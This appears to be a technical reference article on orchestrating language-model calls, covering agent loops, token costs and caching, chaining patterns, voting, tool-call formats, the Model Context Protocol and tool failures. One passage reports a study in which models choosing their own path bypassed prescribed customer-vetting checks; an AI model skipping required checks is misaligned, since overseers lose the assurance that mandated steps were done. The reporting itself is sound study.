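# Orchestration of large language model calls: chaining, tool use, scheduling and stopping conditions

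## What a single model call does and what the orchestrator adds

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. It does this once per request, then does nothing until the next request arrives. Orchestration means making a series of these requests, carrying results from one to the next and acting on the replies. The software that does this is the orchestrator, which engineers also call a harness or a scaffold. Coding assistants and customer-service systems depend on it for jobs that take dozens or hundreds of requests.

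### One call

A model call is one request to a model and the single response it returns. The provider's software first turns the text of the request into tokens. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes tokens as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. A token corresponds to roughly four characters of English. The model uses the sequence of tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the result. The response grows one token at a time, which is why a chat product can show an answer before it is complete.

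Developers train models to produce a special end-of-output token where a response should finish, and generation stops when that token appears. A length limit can stop it earlier. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer asks a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant, writes the start of the answer up to a bracket, and limits the output to one token, so the response is just the letter C. Every response from Anthropic's models includes a field giving the reason it ended, which in this case is the token limit. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists other reasons, including a natural ending, a full context window (the most tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output together) and a tool call. A tool call is structured output in which the model names a function and its arguments, for the orchestrator to execute.

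A model call does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and the next call starts only from its own input. OpenAI's documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". A chat assistant can refer to an earlier message only because the orchestrator has sent the whole exchange again. The transcript is that exchange together with the instructions and everything kept from earlier steps. According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer can write the earlier replies in the transcript instead of using ones the model produced. The model has no separate record of the conversation to compare them with.

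Both companies also offer to store the transcript on their own servers, so that the developer sends only the new message. The model still has to take the whole transcript as input. When a developer continues a conversation by passing the previous response's identifier, OpenAI bills for every earlier token in the chain.

### The loop

Suppose a small firm wants an assistant that reads its unpaid invoices, checks a ledger to see whether each has since been paid, and drafts reminders to the customers who still owe. The assistant needs only three functions, which list the unpaid invoices, return the ledger entry for an invoice number, and save a draft email. Its orchestrator can be about ten lines long. The notes on the right show who or what decides each point.

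```
1  transcript = instructions + tool_list + request   # developer; user
2  repeat at most max_steps times:                   # developer
3      response = call_model(transcript)             # model
4      add response to transcript                    # orchestrator
5      if response contains no tool call:            # model's output
6          return response                           # orchestrator
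7      for each tool_call in response:               # model's output
8          result = run(tool_call)                   # orchestrator; ledger
9          add result to transcript                  # orchestrator
10 return "step limit reached"                       # orchestrator
```

On the first pass, the transcript holds the instructions, descriptions of the three functions and the user's request. The model responds with a tool call that names the listing function. So far it has only produced text, and the function has not run. The orchestrator runs the function, adds the list of, say, forty invoices to the end of the transcript and calls the model again. The model processes the whole transcript, including the list, and returns a tool call for the first ledger entry. A step is one model call and any tool calls that follow from it. The run ends when a response contains no tool call, for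 example when it is a message that 31 drafts are ready. Bolin describes the same cycle in Codex, which repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of more tool calls.

The model and the orchestrator share control at lines 5 and 8. At line 5, the developer wrote the test, but the model's output determines its outcome and therefore whether the run continues. At line 8, the model's output has named a function, but the orchestrator may refuse to run it or hold it until a person approves. The content of the result comes from the ledger, and if the ledger is wrong, the error enters the transcript and is included in every later call. At line 9, the orchestrator can shorten a long result before adding it, and whatever it cuts is absent from all later calls.

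### Workflows and agents

The firm could instead have ordinary code fetch the list, query the ledger for each invoice, discard the paid ones and make one model call per remaining invoice to write a reminder. The model would then never choose the next step. *Building effective agents*, an Anthropic essay of December 2024 by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, distinguishes the two designs by who makes that choice. In a workflow, the developer sets the steps in advance, connecting models and tools through "predefined code paths", whereas in an agent the model's output determines the next step and the use of tools during the run. Calling a system an agent in this sense implies nothing about intent.

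The difference matters in cases the developer did not foresee. For example, a customer may have paid two invoices with one transfer, so that neither amount matches the ledger. The workflow drafts two reminders unless someone wrote a branch for combined payments. The agent might search under the customer's name and find the transfer, or it might draft two mistaken reminders. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and agents for problems that take an unpredictable number of steps. It also warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

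The line between workflows and agents is not sharp. In routing, which Anthropic classes as a workflow, a model call sorts the input and so picks the branch, but only from branches the developer wrote. In another design Anthropic classes as a workflow, one model call splits the task into parts the developer did not define, hands them to other calls and combines the results. It is probably better to ask how much of the path the model's output determines than to expect every system to fit one category.

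The meaning of *agent* varies even more. Some of Anthropic's customers used it only for fully autonomous systems that run for long periods, while others used it for prescriptive workflows. Bolin uses it for the program around the model that executes tool calls. In *Building effective agents*, a blog post about Anthropic's essay of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison complained that most people who use the term assume everyone else shares their definition.

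The techniques are only a few years older than the essay. In October 2021 Wu, Terry and Cai presented AI Chains, a system in which people linked several prompts so that each output became the next input, an early form of prompt chaining. In October 2022 Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as a Wikipedia search, with each result added to the text before the model continues. The loop above descends from ReAct. Also in October 2022, Harrison Chase released LangChain, an open-source library that soon packaged both patterns for other developers. AutoGPT followed in March 2023 and ran a similar loop on whatever objective a user typed in.

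### The cost of sending the transcript again

Providers charge by the token, for input as well as output, and the loop sends the same text many times. Let the transcript start at *c* tokens and let each step add *d* tokens, which include the model's response and the tool results. The first call reads *c* tokens, the second *c* + *d*, and the call at step *k* reads *c* + (*k* − 1)*d*. Over *N* steps the starting text contributes *Nc*. The additions contribute *d* multiplied by 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1), and that sum equals *N*(*N* − 1)/2. The total is therefore

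total input = *Nc* + *dN*(*N* − 1)/2

With *c* = 5,000 and *d* = 2,000, ten steps use 140,000 input tokens and a hundred steps use 10.4 million. Ten times as many steps require about 74 times as much input because the second term grows with the square of *N*.

These values are realistic for coding work. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. When the input grew from one step to the next, it grew by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. The sessions used 54.9 billion input tokens and 187 million output tokens, a ratio of almost 300 to one. The developers came from the researchers' own circle, so the figures may not carry over to other users, but a controlled comparison also found heavy token use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues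 (2026) ran eight models on 500 software repair tasks, carrying the full history forward at each round, and found that a task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. They attribute the gap to "exponential" growth in input. If each step adds a roughly constant amount, total input grows quadratically, which is slower than exponential growth but still fast enough to dominate token use in a long run.

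The formula also lets us compare the firm's two designs. An agent that makes one tool call per step needs 82 steps for forty invoices: one to list them, forty lookups, forty drafts and a closing message. That comes to about 7.1 million input tokens. If the workflow makes forty separate calls, each with the same 5,000 tokens of instructions and 2,000 tokens about one invoice, the total is 280,000. The agent's later calls include the text of every earlier invoice, most of which is irrelevant to the current one.

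Caching reduces the cost of rereading. As a model processes each token, it computes intermediate results, called key-value states, that it needs for every later token. A provider can store these states for the beginning of a request, called the prefix, and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens. This works well in the loop because each transcript is the previous one with something added at the end. For its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price to store a prefix and a tenth or a twentieth of the ordinary price to reuse it. At the one-tenth rate, using the same prefix in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as reading it once at the ordinary price, compared with ten times as much without caching.

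In October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed input for Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens, with $5 per million to store tokens in the cache and $0.20 per million to reuse them. The table uses these prices and the example values in the same sum to show the effect on the whole loop. It leaves out the cost of output and assumes that every call finds its earlier text in the cache.

| Steps | Input tokens | Price without caching | Price with caching |
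|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140,000 | $0.56 | $0.14 |
| 100 | 10.4 million | $41.60 | $3.05 |
| 200 | 40.8 million | $163.20 | $10.09 |

Even with the large discount, doubling the run from 100 steps to 200 more than triples the price. Bolin writes that cache hits make the work of running the model linear in the length of the conversation instead of quadratic. That is true of computing the stored states, which happens once per token. But the provider charges for each reuse, so the bill keeps its quadratic term, at a lower rate. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on reducing the token use of coding agents, notes that caching lowers the price of repeated text but not the number of tokens processed.

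*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested four models from three providers on long tasks with many tool calls and found that prompt caching cut costs by 41% to 80%. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache. These tokens cost about a tenth of the normal price but still made up 59.5% of the total cost, while output made up 11.2%. If cached tokens cost a twentieth of the normal price, their share of the total for the same mix of tokens would fall to about 42%.

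The saving also depends on details of the orchestrator that are easy to get wrong. Changing a single character near the start of the transcript prevents the cache from being used for anything after it. PrivateGPT, a program for asking questions about private documents, put the current time, to a fraction of a second, at the front of every request, so no request matched the one before. Its developers fixed this by giving only the date. In *Silent and Costly*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found 120 caching faults in the repair histories of ten popular open-source agents, and 108 of them raised the bill without causing an error or a wrong answer. The count covers only faults that someone noticed and repaired, so it doesn't show how common caching faults are, and silent faults are the most likely to be missing from it.

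The cache can also expire between calls. Zhu and colleagues found that most misses came after a pause in which a person read the last answer and typed the next request. If the cache expires while the invoice agent waits at its fiftieth step for a manager's approval, the next call must store about 103,000 tokens again, which costs 52 cents instead of 2.

The context window limits this growth. Before the transcript reaches that limit, an orchestrator can replace it with a much shorter summary, which engineers call compaction. Bolin explains that Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. If compaction brings the transcript back to about its starting length every *M* steps, total input grows linearly, by roughly *c* + *d*(*M* − 1)/2 per step. The new text no longer matches the cache from the start of the summary onward, and the model's input lacks any invoice detail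 that the summary omits unless a later tool call fetches it again.

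## Chaining: passing one call's output to the next

The workflow version of the invoice assistant was cheap because each call received only the text it needed. Developers build such workflows by chaining, which means splitting a job into smaller model calls and writing code that puts the output of one call into the input of another. Chaining also creates new places for a job to go wrong, since a mistake in one output becomes part of the next input.

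### Five patterns

Anthropic's essay on agents describes five common patterns, and Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building these systems, includes templates for several of them.

In a sequential chain, the first call receives the original input and each later call receives the previous call's output. Anthropic gives the example of writing a document and then translating it. An early mistake reaches every later step, and a later call cannot restore a detail that an earlier one dropped.

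In routing, the call that picks the branch returns only a label. A developer might use the label to send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. If the label is wrong, the input goes to a prompt written for a different kind of input, and the model often gives a fluent answer to the wrong question.

Calls can run in parallel in two ways, both of which save time. In the first, each call works on a different piece of the input, such as one page of a scanned document, and code merges the results. Errors tend to occur where the pieces meet, for example when a table continues onto a new page and the call for that page doesn't include the column headings. In the second, several calls receive the same input and code takes the most common answer, which fails when the calls make the same mistake.

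One call, the coordinator, can divide a task among other calls, the workers. If the coordinator omits a subtask or gives a worker too little background, the combined answer can be wrong even when every worker does its part correctly.

In generate-and-evaluate, one call produces a draft and an evaluator accepts or rejects it, often with comments for a revision. The evaluator can be a second model call or an ordinary program, and it may accept bad work or reject good work. The number of drafting and evaluation rounds needs a limit.

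### The AI Chains experiment

The early evidence for splitting tasks comes from a small user study in *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021). The 20 participants were recruited at a large software company, and none were machine learning specialists. Each person did one of two tasks twice, once with a chain and once with a single text box, with up to 25 minutes per attempt. Both interfaces used LaMDA, a Google model about the size of GPT-3. One task was to turn blunt feedback on a colleague's presentation into a friendly paragraph with suggestions for each of three problems. The chain extracted the problems, generated suggestions for each and then composed the paragraph. The other task was to make varied English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris.

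Two raters who did not know which interface had produced which result preferred the results from the chained interface 85% and 80% of the time. Participants rated their control over the system at 6.2 out of 7 with the chain and 4.5 without it. They took 14.6 minutes on average with the chain and 12.4 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The participants could edit the text between steps, and often did. With the chain, 77% of their interventions refined the model's text, compared with 41% in the text box. The raters were therefore judging a chain that a person had corrected, so their ratings are weak evidence of how the same chain would perform unattended. A very small case study in the same paper comes closer to testing that. A chain for repairing faulty chart specifications identified the broken design rule in all five test cases, while single prompts identified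 it in at most one. Only two of the chain's proposed fixes were useful.

Wu and colleagues also noted that splitting a task can make the result worse. If a speaker is both quiet and unengaging, one suggestion might address both problems, but separate calls address each problem on its own. The composing step also never received the original feedback, so it could not correct a distorted summary. Current models can do either of these tasks in one call, so the reason to chain calls is now less that the model is weak and more that the work can be checked partway through.

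### An invoice chain with checks

Suppose the firm's invoices exist only as scans, so that one call must read each invoice before another can write the reminder. A fixed chain could look like this:

```
1  for number in unpaid_invoices():               # code
2      record = ledger(number)                    # code
3      if record.paid: continue                   # code
4      facts = call_model(EXTRACT, scan(number))  # model
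5      if facts.amount != record.amount:          # check
6          retry line 4 once, then ask a person
7      draft = call_model(WRITE, facts)           # model
8      if draft lacks number, amount or due date: # check
9          retry line 7 once, then ask a person
10     save(draft)                                # code
```

The check at line 5 catches a misread digit before it reaches a customer. Both checks are ordinary code, so they use no tokens and always return the same result for the same text. But they miss some problems. A rude draft with the right figures passes, and so does a reminder to the customer who paid two invoices with one transfer, because the ledger still shows both as unpaid. A model evaluating the draft could catch the rudeness, but it would make errors of its own.

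A check should examine the output itself, because a step can finish normally and still produce bad output. *NeuroPilot* (2026) compares two versions of a system for processing brain scans, one with an agent making the decisions and one with fixed rules. Both versions reported success on all 1,600 subjects, but the files were valid for only 94.9% of subjects with the agent and 86.6% with the rules.

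How a chain handles a failed check also affects how often it finishes. An error message usually contains information that a plain retry doesn't use. In *CAX-Agent* (2026), a system that writes scripts for engineering simulations completed 69% of its runs without error recovery, 77% when fixed rules handled recovery and 93% when a model did.

### How errors accumulate

If each of *n* independent steps succeeds with probability *p*, the whole chain succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Even when each step works 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time.

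If a checker after each step catches 90% of errors, never rejects correct work and allows one retry, each step succeeds with probability 0.99891. This is the sum of 0.99, the probability of succeeding at once, and 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.00891, the probability that the step fails, the checker catches the error and the retry succeeds. The probability that all of a hundred steps succeed is then about 0.90.

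| Steps | No checker | Checker catches 90% | Checker catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.34 | 0.82 |

Further retries hardly help. Even with unlimited retries, the hundred-step chain's success rate with the 90% checker reaches only about 0.904, because nearly all the remaining failures are errors the checker missed. Improving the checker helps much more than adding retries. If the checker also wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, and the chain accepts whatever the retry produces, success over a hundred steps falls to about 0.85.

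These figures depend heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently, which often doesn't hold. Chains with the same average success rate per step can succeed at very different rates. If 99 steps of a 100-step chain always work and one always fails, the average is 0.99 and the chain never succeeds. If instead every step fails on one input in a hundred and works on all the others, the average is again 0.99, but the chain succeeds 99% of the time. A retry may also repeat the original mistake, since the same model receives the same input. Where the transcript keeps earlier output, one error can make later ones more likely.

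### Voting

Making the same call several times and taking the majority answer can also reduce errors. Researchers call this self-consistency when the calls sample different lines of reasoning from one model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts the typical gain at 10 to 20 percentage points over a single line of written reasoning.

On paper the gains can be enormous. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, calculate that five votes reduce a 5% error rate to about 0.1%. The authors work at Lyzr, a company that builds agent software, and their calculation assumes that the voters err independently. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the correction for voters that do not. If *ρ* is the average correlation between whether one voter is right and whether another is, the variance of the share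 of correct votes among *N* voters is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

By this measure, *N* votes are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. With a correlation *ρ* of 0.2, five votes are equivalent to 2.8 independent votes, and however many votes are added, they are never equivalent to more than five.

*EvoMAS* (2026) describes a case in which six identical workers evaluated a logical expression by translating it into Python. Five made the same mistake with the brackets, so the majority answer was wrong. The system then replaced the six workers with a separate verifier and two solvers that used different sampling settings.

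Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise, a majority of five independent votes is correct only 32% of the time. With open-ended answers, such as programs, votes scatter because two correct answers rarely match character for character. *DIANOIA* (2026) found that voting over five samples gained only 2 points on a set of short programming tasks.

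### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting in a chain to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *D* discs, the shortest solution takes 2*ᴰ* − 1 moves. Earlier tests had found that reasoning models writing out the whole solution usually solved five or six discs but failed almost completely on larger stacks. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 discs, which take 1,048,575 moves, and counted a single wrong move as failure.

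Each move had its own model call. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a procedure to follow. The procedure was to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and code inserted both into the next prompt. No call received the earlier history, so each call's input stayed about the same size and total input grew in proportion to the number of steps, without the quadratic term of an agent's loop.

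At each step, code sampled responses until one answer led every other by *k* votes. In the worst case all wrong responses agree with each other, and the correct answer then wins with probability

*pᵏ*/(*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)

The chance of completing *s* steps is this number raised to the power *s*, and each step takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) calls. If *p* is 0.99, a lead of two votes gives a 99% chance of completing a hundred steps without error, and a lead of four gives the same chance for the million-step puzzle. The puzzle is ten thousand times longer, but the calls per step only double, from about two to about four. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*.

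Voting works only if each vote covers a small piece of the task. When one call produces many moves, two responses must match on all of them to count as the same vote, and the chance of a match shrinks exponentially with the number of moves. At the same *p*, asking for a thousand moves per call would multiply the cost by more than 10,000.

The system made every move correctly in the full run, which used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and a lead of three votes. Code also discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which the researchers call red-flagging. In their data, the error rate was about one in a thousand for shorter responses and about one in ten for those longer than roughly 700 tokens.

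The errors were not fully independent even here. Before red-flagging, the first two votes were both wrong on well over the one or two steps that independence predicts. One step needed 18 votes. In the wrong responses the paper prints for that step, the model misread which disc was on top of a peg and proposed an illegal move. Two of these responses made the same illegal move but wrote down the resulting position differently, so the code counted them as separate answers, which probably helped the correct answer win.

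The method may not carry over to other work because it depends on features of the puzzle that are rare elsewhere. The researchers supplied the procedure, the current position held everything a call needed to know, and each step had exactly one right answer. A debt collector deciding whether a customer has a genuine dispute has no such procedure. A few lines of ordinary code could also have solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they were testing whether models can execute a plan, not whether they can find one. In a first attempt at automating the division into steps, the researchers had models break multiplications into simpler ones and vote on the proposals. This solved every five-digit problem tested and about 95% of the six-digit ones, but multiplication, like the puzzle, has a well-known decomposition.

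In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) dispute how widely the method works, even when the procedure is known. They tested it on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of coloured pieces swap sides by sliding and jumping. Each call again produced one move, and a move needed a lead of three votes to be accepted. With o4-mini, voting solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces per colour, 16% with 12 and none with 13, although the last takes only 195 moves. The model was almost always right on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and extra votes confirmed the error.

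Their own method looks ahead where votes disagree. The model predicts eight moves from the current position and eight from the one before, and code settles the disputed move by a vote among these longer predictions. This solved 76% of the 13-piece puzzles but used nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting.

However, the comparison left out red-flagging, which may matter a good deal. On the hardest moves that Pushkin and Abbé print, o4-mini mostly dropped a piece from a long row of identical ones, which left the board too short. Meyerson and colleagues' parser rejects any position that does not contain each of the 20 discs exactly once, and a similar count would reject these boards. The criticism is much stronger for systematic errors that aren't visible in the output, and most business tasks probably have many of those.

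### Fixed chains and agents compared

In the million-step system, code rather than the model determined the sequence of steps. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that this should be the general rule because, when a model's output determines the next step, the system samples its control flow from a probability distribution, and even a better model cannot guarantee the sequence. The argument about guarantees is correct, but a guaranteed sequence is useful only if the developer chose the right one.

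The largest recent comparison tests whether enforcing a known procedure helps. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, ran 15,475 trials with four open-weight models on 13 business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods. In one condition, the model received the whole procedure in its instructions and chose its own path. In the other, a server released one step at a time. Without enforcement, the models called at least half the expected tools in 76–95% of trials, depending on the model. Enforcement raised that range to 95–99%.

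In the same study, when models chose their own path through a procedure for vetting business customers, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from trials that bypassed the prescribed checks. Enforcing the steps reduced this to between 0% and 8%. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the skipped checks.

The gain in accuracy went to the weakest model, Ministral 3 8B, which improved by 6.5 points when only correct answers from trials that followed the procedure were counted. The three larger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points of ordinary accuracy, perhaps because they could no longer look ahead or correct a flaw in the procedure. The compliance measure is also lenient, since it requires only half of the expected tools. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, enforcement lowered compliance for two models, from 87% to 84% and from 89% to 83%.

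Agents do better than fixed workflows when the inputs are irregular. In *NeuroPilot*, the agent sent all 1,720 subjects to the right processing steps, while fixed rules did so for 81% and often mishandled damaged scans. The developers concede that more rules could also have reached 100%, but someone would have had to foresee each case. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) likewise found that the same model repaired research code successfully more often as an agent than in a prompt-based workflow. In this kind of repair, the next step depends on the last error message.

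That flexibility comes with variation between runs. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared an agent with a conventional script on a healthcare portal and found that both had the same success rate at each step. When the researchers repeated the work on the same patients, the agent's results varied more than the script's. The agent's accuracy at classifying exams changed by 3.5 percentage points, and its recall, the share of relevant exams it found, changed by 7.0 points.

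Microsoft recommends deciding separately at each step whether code, a model or a person should determine what happens next. The invoice firm could keep its fixed chain for ordinary cases and use code to find customers whose payments match no single invoice. It would send only those customers' cases to an agent, which could search for a combined transfer before anyone drafts a reminder.

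## How a model calls a tool

Ordinary code queries the ledger in the firm's fixed chain, but in the agent version a model writes each query as text, and the orchestrator has to recognise that text as a tool call, check it and carry it out. The sample messages below follow one query in Anthropic's format, with a few fields omitted. Other providers use much the same cycle with different field names.

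### One ledger lookup, message by message

Before the run starts, the developer writes a definition of each function, which includes a name, a description in plain English and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the function accepts.

```
{
  "name": "get_ledger_entry",
  "description": "Return the amount due and the amount paid
                  for one invoice. Cannot search by customer.",
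  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "invoice_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^INV-[0-9]{4}$"}
    },
    "required": ["invoice_id"]
  }
}
```

The pattern accepts only "INV-" followed by four digits. The definition goes into the transcript. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model receives the schema and later the result, but never the implementation, which here is the code that queries the ledger. The description therefore has to mention anything that affects when to use the function, such as its inability to search by customer.

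Once the transcript contains the forty invoices, the orchestrator makes another model call and receives this response:

```
{
  "stop_reason": "tool_use",
  "content": [
    {"type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_07",
     "name": "get_ledger_entry",
     "input": {"invoice_id": "INV-1043"}}
  ]
}
```

When the `stop_reason` field is `tool_use`, the response requests a tool, and the orchestrator's loop continues for as long as this value comes back. Each tool call has its own `id` so that the orchestrator can match each result to its call when a response contains several calls.

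A model calls a tool by outputting a request, which other software acts on. The model "never runs anything on its own", in Anthropic's words. This is also true of tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search. If a response contains the sentence "I have saved the reminder" but no tool call, no reminder has been saved.

The orchestrator now validates the request. It checks that the developer has registered a function called `get_ledger_entry`, that the arguments fit the schema and that this run has permission to use the function. Then it runs the function with the firm's password for the ledger, which never has to enter the transcript. It puts the answer in a result with the same label:

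```
{"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "toolu_07",
 "content": "INV-1043: due 1,200.00, paid 0.00"}
```

According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, this result goes in a message with the role "user", which is also the role used for a person's messages. The orchestrator adds the tool call and the result to the transcript and calls the model again. The model will probably respond with a tool call for the next invoice.

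### How models came to produce tool calls

The earliest of these systems used models with no training in calling tools. In the ReAct experiments of 2022, Yao and colleagues put a few worked examples of thoughts, actions and results in the prompt. The model continued the pattern, and a short program looked for lines in the action format, ran the search given there and added the results to the prompt. This worked only when the model imitated the examples closely, since the program could not run an action with a missing bracket or an invented name.

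Toolformer, which Schick and colleagues at Meta published in February 2023, trained a model to make the calls. The researchers had a model with 6.7 billion parameters insert possible tool calls into ordinary text. They ran each call and tested whether it helped the model predict the words that followed. Take the sentence "31 of the 40 customers, or 77.5%, still owe money". A calculator call for 31/40 just before the percentage makes the figure much easier to predict. Let *L*⁺ be the prediction error when the model's input includes the call and its result. Let *L*⁻ be the error with no call or with a call but no result, whichever is lower. The researchers kept the call only if

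*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is a fixed threshold. They then trained the model on the text with the surviving calls in place. It outscored GPT-3, a model about 26 times larger, on several tests, including arithmetic problems. But it could not feed one tool's output into another, because the researchers had generated each call separately.

Model developers now train models on whole runs with tools. Anthropic publishes schemas for common jobs such as running shell commands and editing files, and has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that used those schemas. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than equivalent custom tools, but gives no figure. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* describes an older method, in which developers defined functions in the prompt, and recommends the newer structured format as more reliable.

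A provider can also force the output to fit the schema. At each position, software can exclude the tokens that would break the schema and pick from the rest. After the characters "INV-", for example, only digits remain. This guarantees the form of a tool call but not its content, so if the model outputs INV-1034 instead of INV-1043, the call still fits the schema.

A schema can also leave the correct usage of a tool unclear. For example, a schema in Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* defines a due date only as text, so "Nov 6, 2024" and "2024-11-06" are both valid. In an internal test, adding sample tool calls to the definitions raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%.

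### The Model Context Protocol

Developers still have to connect the function to the ledger. If ten agent programs each need their own connector to each of twenty services, developers have to write 200. With a common interface, each program and each service implements it once, for a total of 30 implementations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, has become the standard interface of this kind. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software libraries.

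A service offers its functions through an MCP server. The orchestrator requests the server's list of tools and copies their descriptions and schemas into the transcript. When the model's output names one of them, the orchestrator sends the server a request. In the current version, 2026-07-28, the main part of a request for the ledger lookup looks like this:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
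 "params": {"name": "get_ledger_entry",
            "arguments": {"invoice_id": "INV-1043"}}}
```

Headers before this part give the protocol version and repeat the tool's name, so software along the way can route the request without parsing the rest. MCP governs only the exchange between the orchestrator and the service, so the model's own output can stay the same.

The main change in this version is that the protocol no longer has sessions. Each request carries everything needed to process it, so any copy of the server can answer. If a tool must keep track of something between calls, such as a half-finished batch of reminders, the server returns an identifier, which the model includes as an argument in the next call. If a tool needs confirmation from a person, the server replies that it needs input, and the orchestrator resends the original request with the answer attached. The next version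 is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

Connecting a service is now easy, so developers can end up with many tools. Anthropic counted about 55,000 tokens of definitions in a setup with five servers and 58 tools. The loop sends them again at every step, so over a hundred steps they add 5.5 million input tokens. Long lists also lead to mistakes, especially when tools have similar names. Anthropic's solution is a search tool that loads only the definitions a task needs. In internal tests, it cut token use by 85% and raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, from 49% to 74%. The current MCP version also helps reduce cost by returning tool lists in a fixed order, because a reordered list would change the start of the transcript and prevent the provider from reusing its cache.

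### Tool calls written as code

The invoice agent's forty lookups all follow one rule, but each takes a separate model call. Instead, the model can write a short program that does all of them:

```
unpaid = []
for invoice in list_unpaid_invoices():
    entry = get_ledger_entry(invoice["id"])
    if entry["paid"] < entry["due"]:
        unpaid.append(invoice)
print(unpaid)
```

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how this works with Claude. The program runs in an isolated environment and pauses at each function call. The orchestrator runs the function and returns the result to the program, which continues without another model call. Only what the program prints enters the transcript. With the figures used earlier, the listing and the forty lookups take one step instead of 41. If all forty customers still need a reminder and the printed list is no longer than an ordinary result,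 the whole run uses about 1.9 million input tokens instead of 7.1 million.

Anthropic's measured savings are smaller and depend on the task. On a test with a project-management agent and 75 tools, code-based calling reduced billed input tokens by about 38% and left accuracy unchanged. On complex research tasks, average use fell 37%, from 43,588 tokens to 27,297. But on τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which each turn needs only one or two tool calls in sequence, scores stayed the same and the cost rose by about 8%. These are a company's figures for its own product, though the result on τ²-bench is expected, because a program saves little when the model has to process each result before choosing the next call.

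The model also doesn't see information that the program leaves out of the transcript. For example, a customer who paid two invoices with one transfer appears twice in the printed list, as owing both, and the ledger entries that might have revealed the transfer are missing.

### When a tool call fails

Malformed arguments are the easiest failure to handle because nothing has run yet. If the response leaves out the invoice number, the orchestrator returns a result with an error flag and a message such as "Missing required 'invoice_id'". Anthropic says Claude will then retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. A message that names the missing argument works better than a bare "error" because the next model call can use it to correct the mistake.

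An empty result is harder to handle because it can look like success. If a ledger query returns nothing, the invoice may have no payments, the invoice number may not exist or the query may be faulty. Anthropic's format accepts a result with no content, which gives the model no indication of the cause. The developer can prevent this by making the function return a sentence such as "No ledger entry exists for INV-1043".

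Wrong tool results can also make an agent fail. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) recorded agents' tool results and replayed the runs with one of 12 types of fault inserted, such as a value that was a week out of date. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the worst passed 77. The agents rarely crashed; in most failures, they confidently used a wrong result.

A timeout occurs when the orchestrator receives no reply within a set period. The request may never have arrived, or the service may have done the work but its reply was lost. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calls the second case a timeout after dispatch. It also describes partial success, in which a service carries out only some of a compound operation and may still report success.

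Repeating a failed tool call helps only if the cause of the failure can go away by itself. In the test environment of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a retry after a timeout succeeds half the time, so three retries clear 87.5% of timeouts, but a retry after a refused permission always fails. An orchestrator should therefore classify the error before retrying. It can repeat a timed-out read after a short wait that grows with each attempt, and pass a permission error straight to a person.

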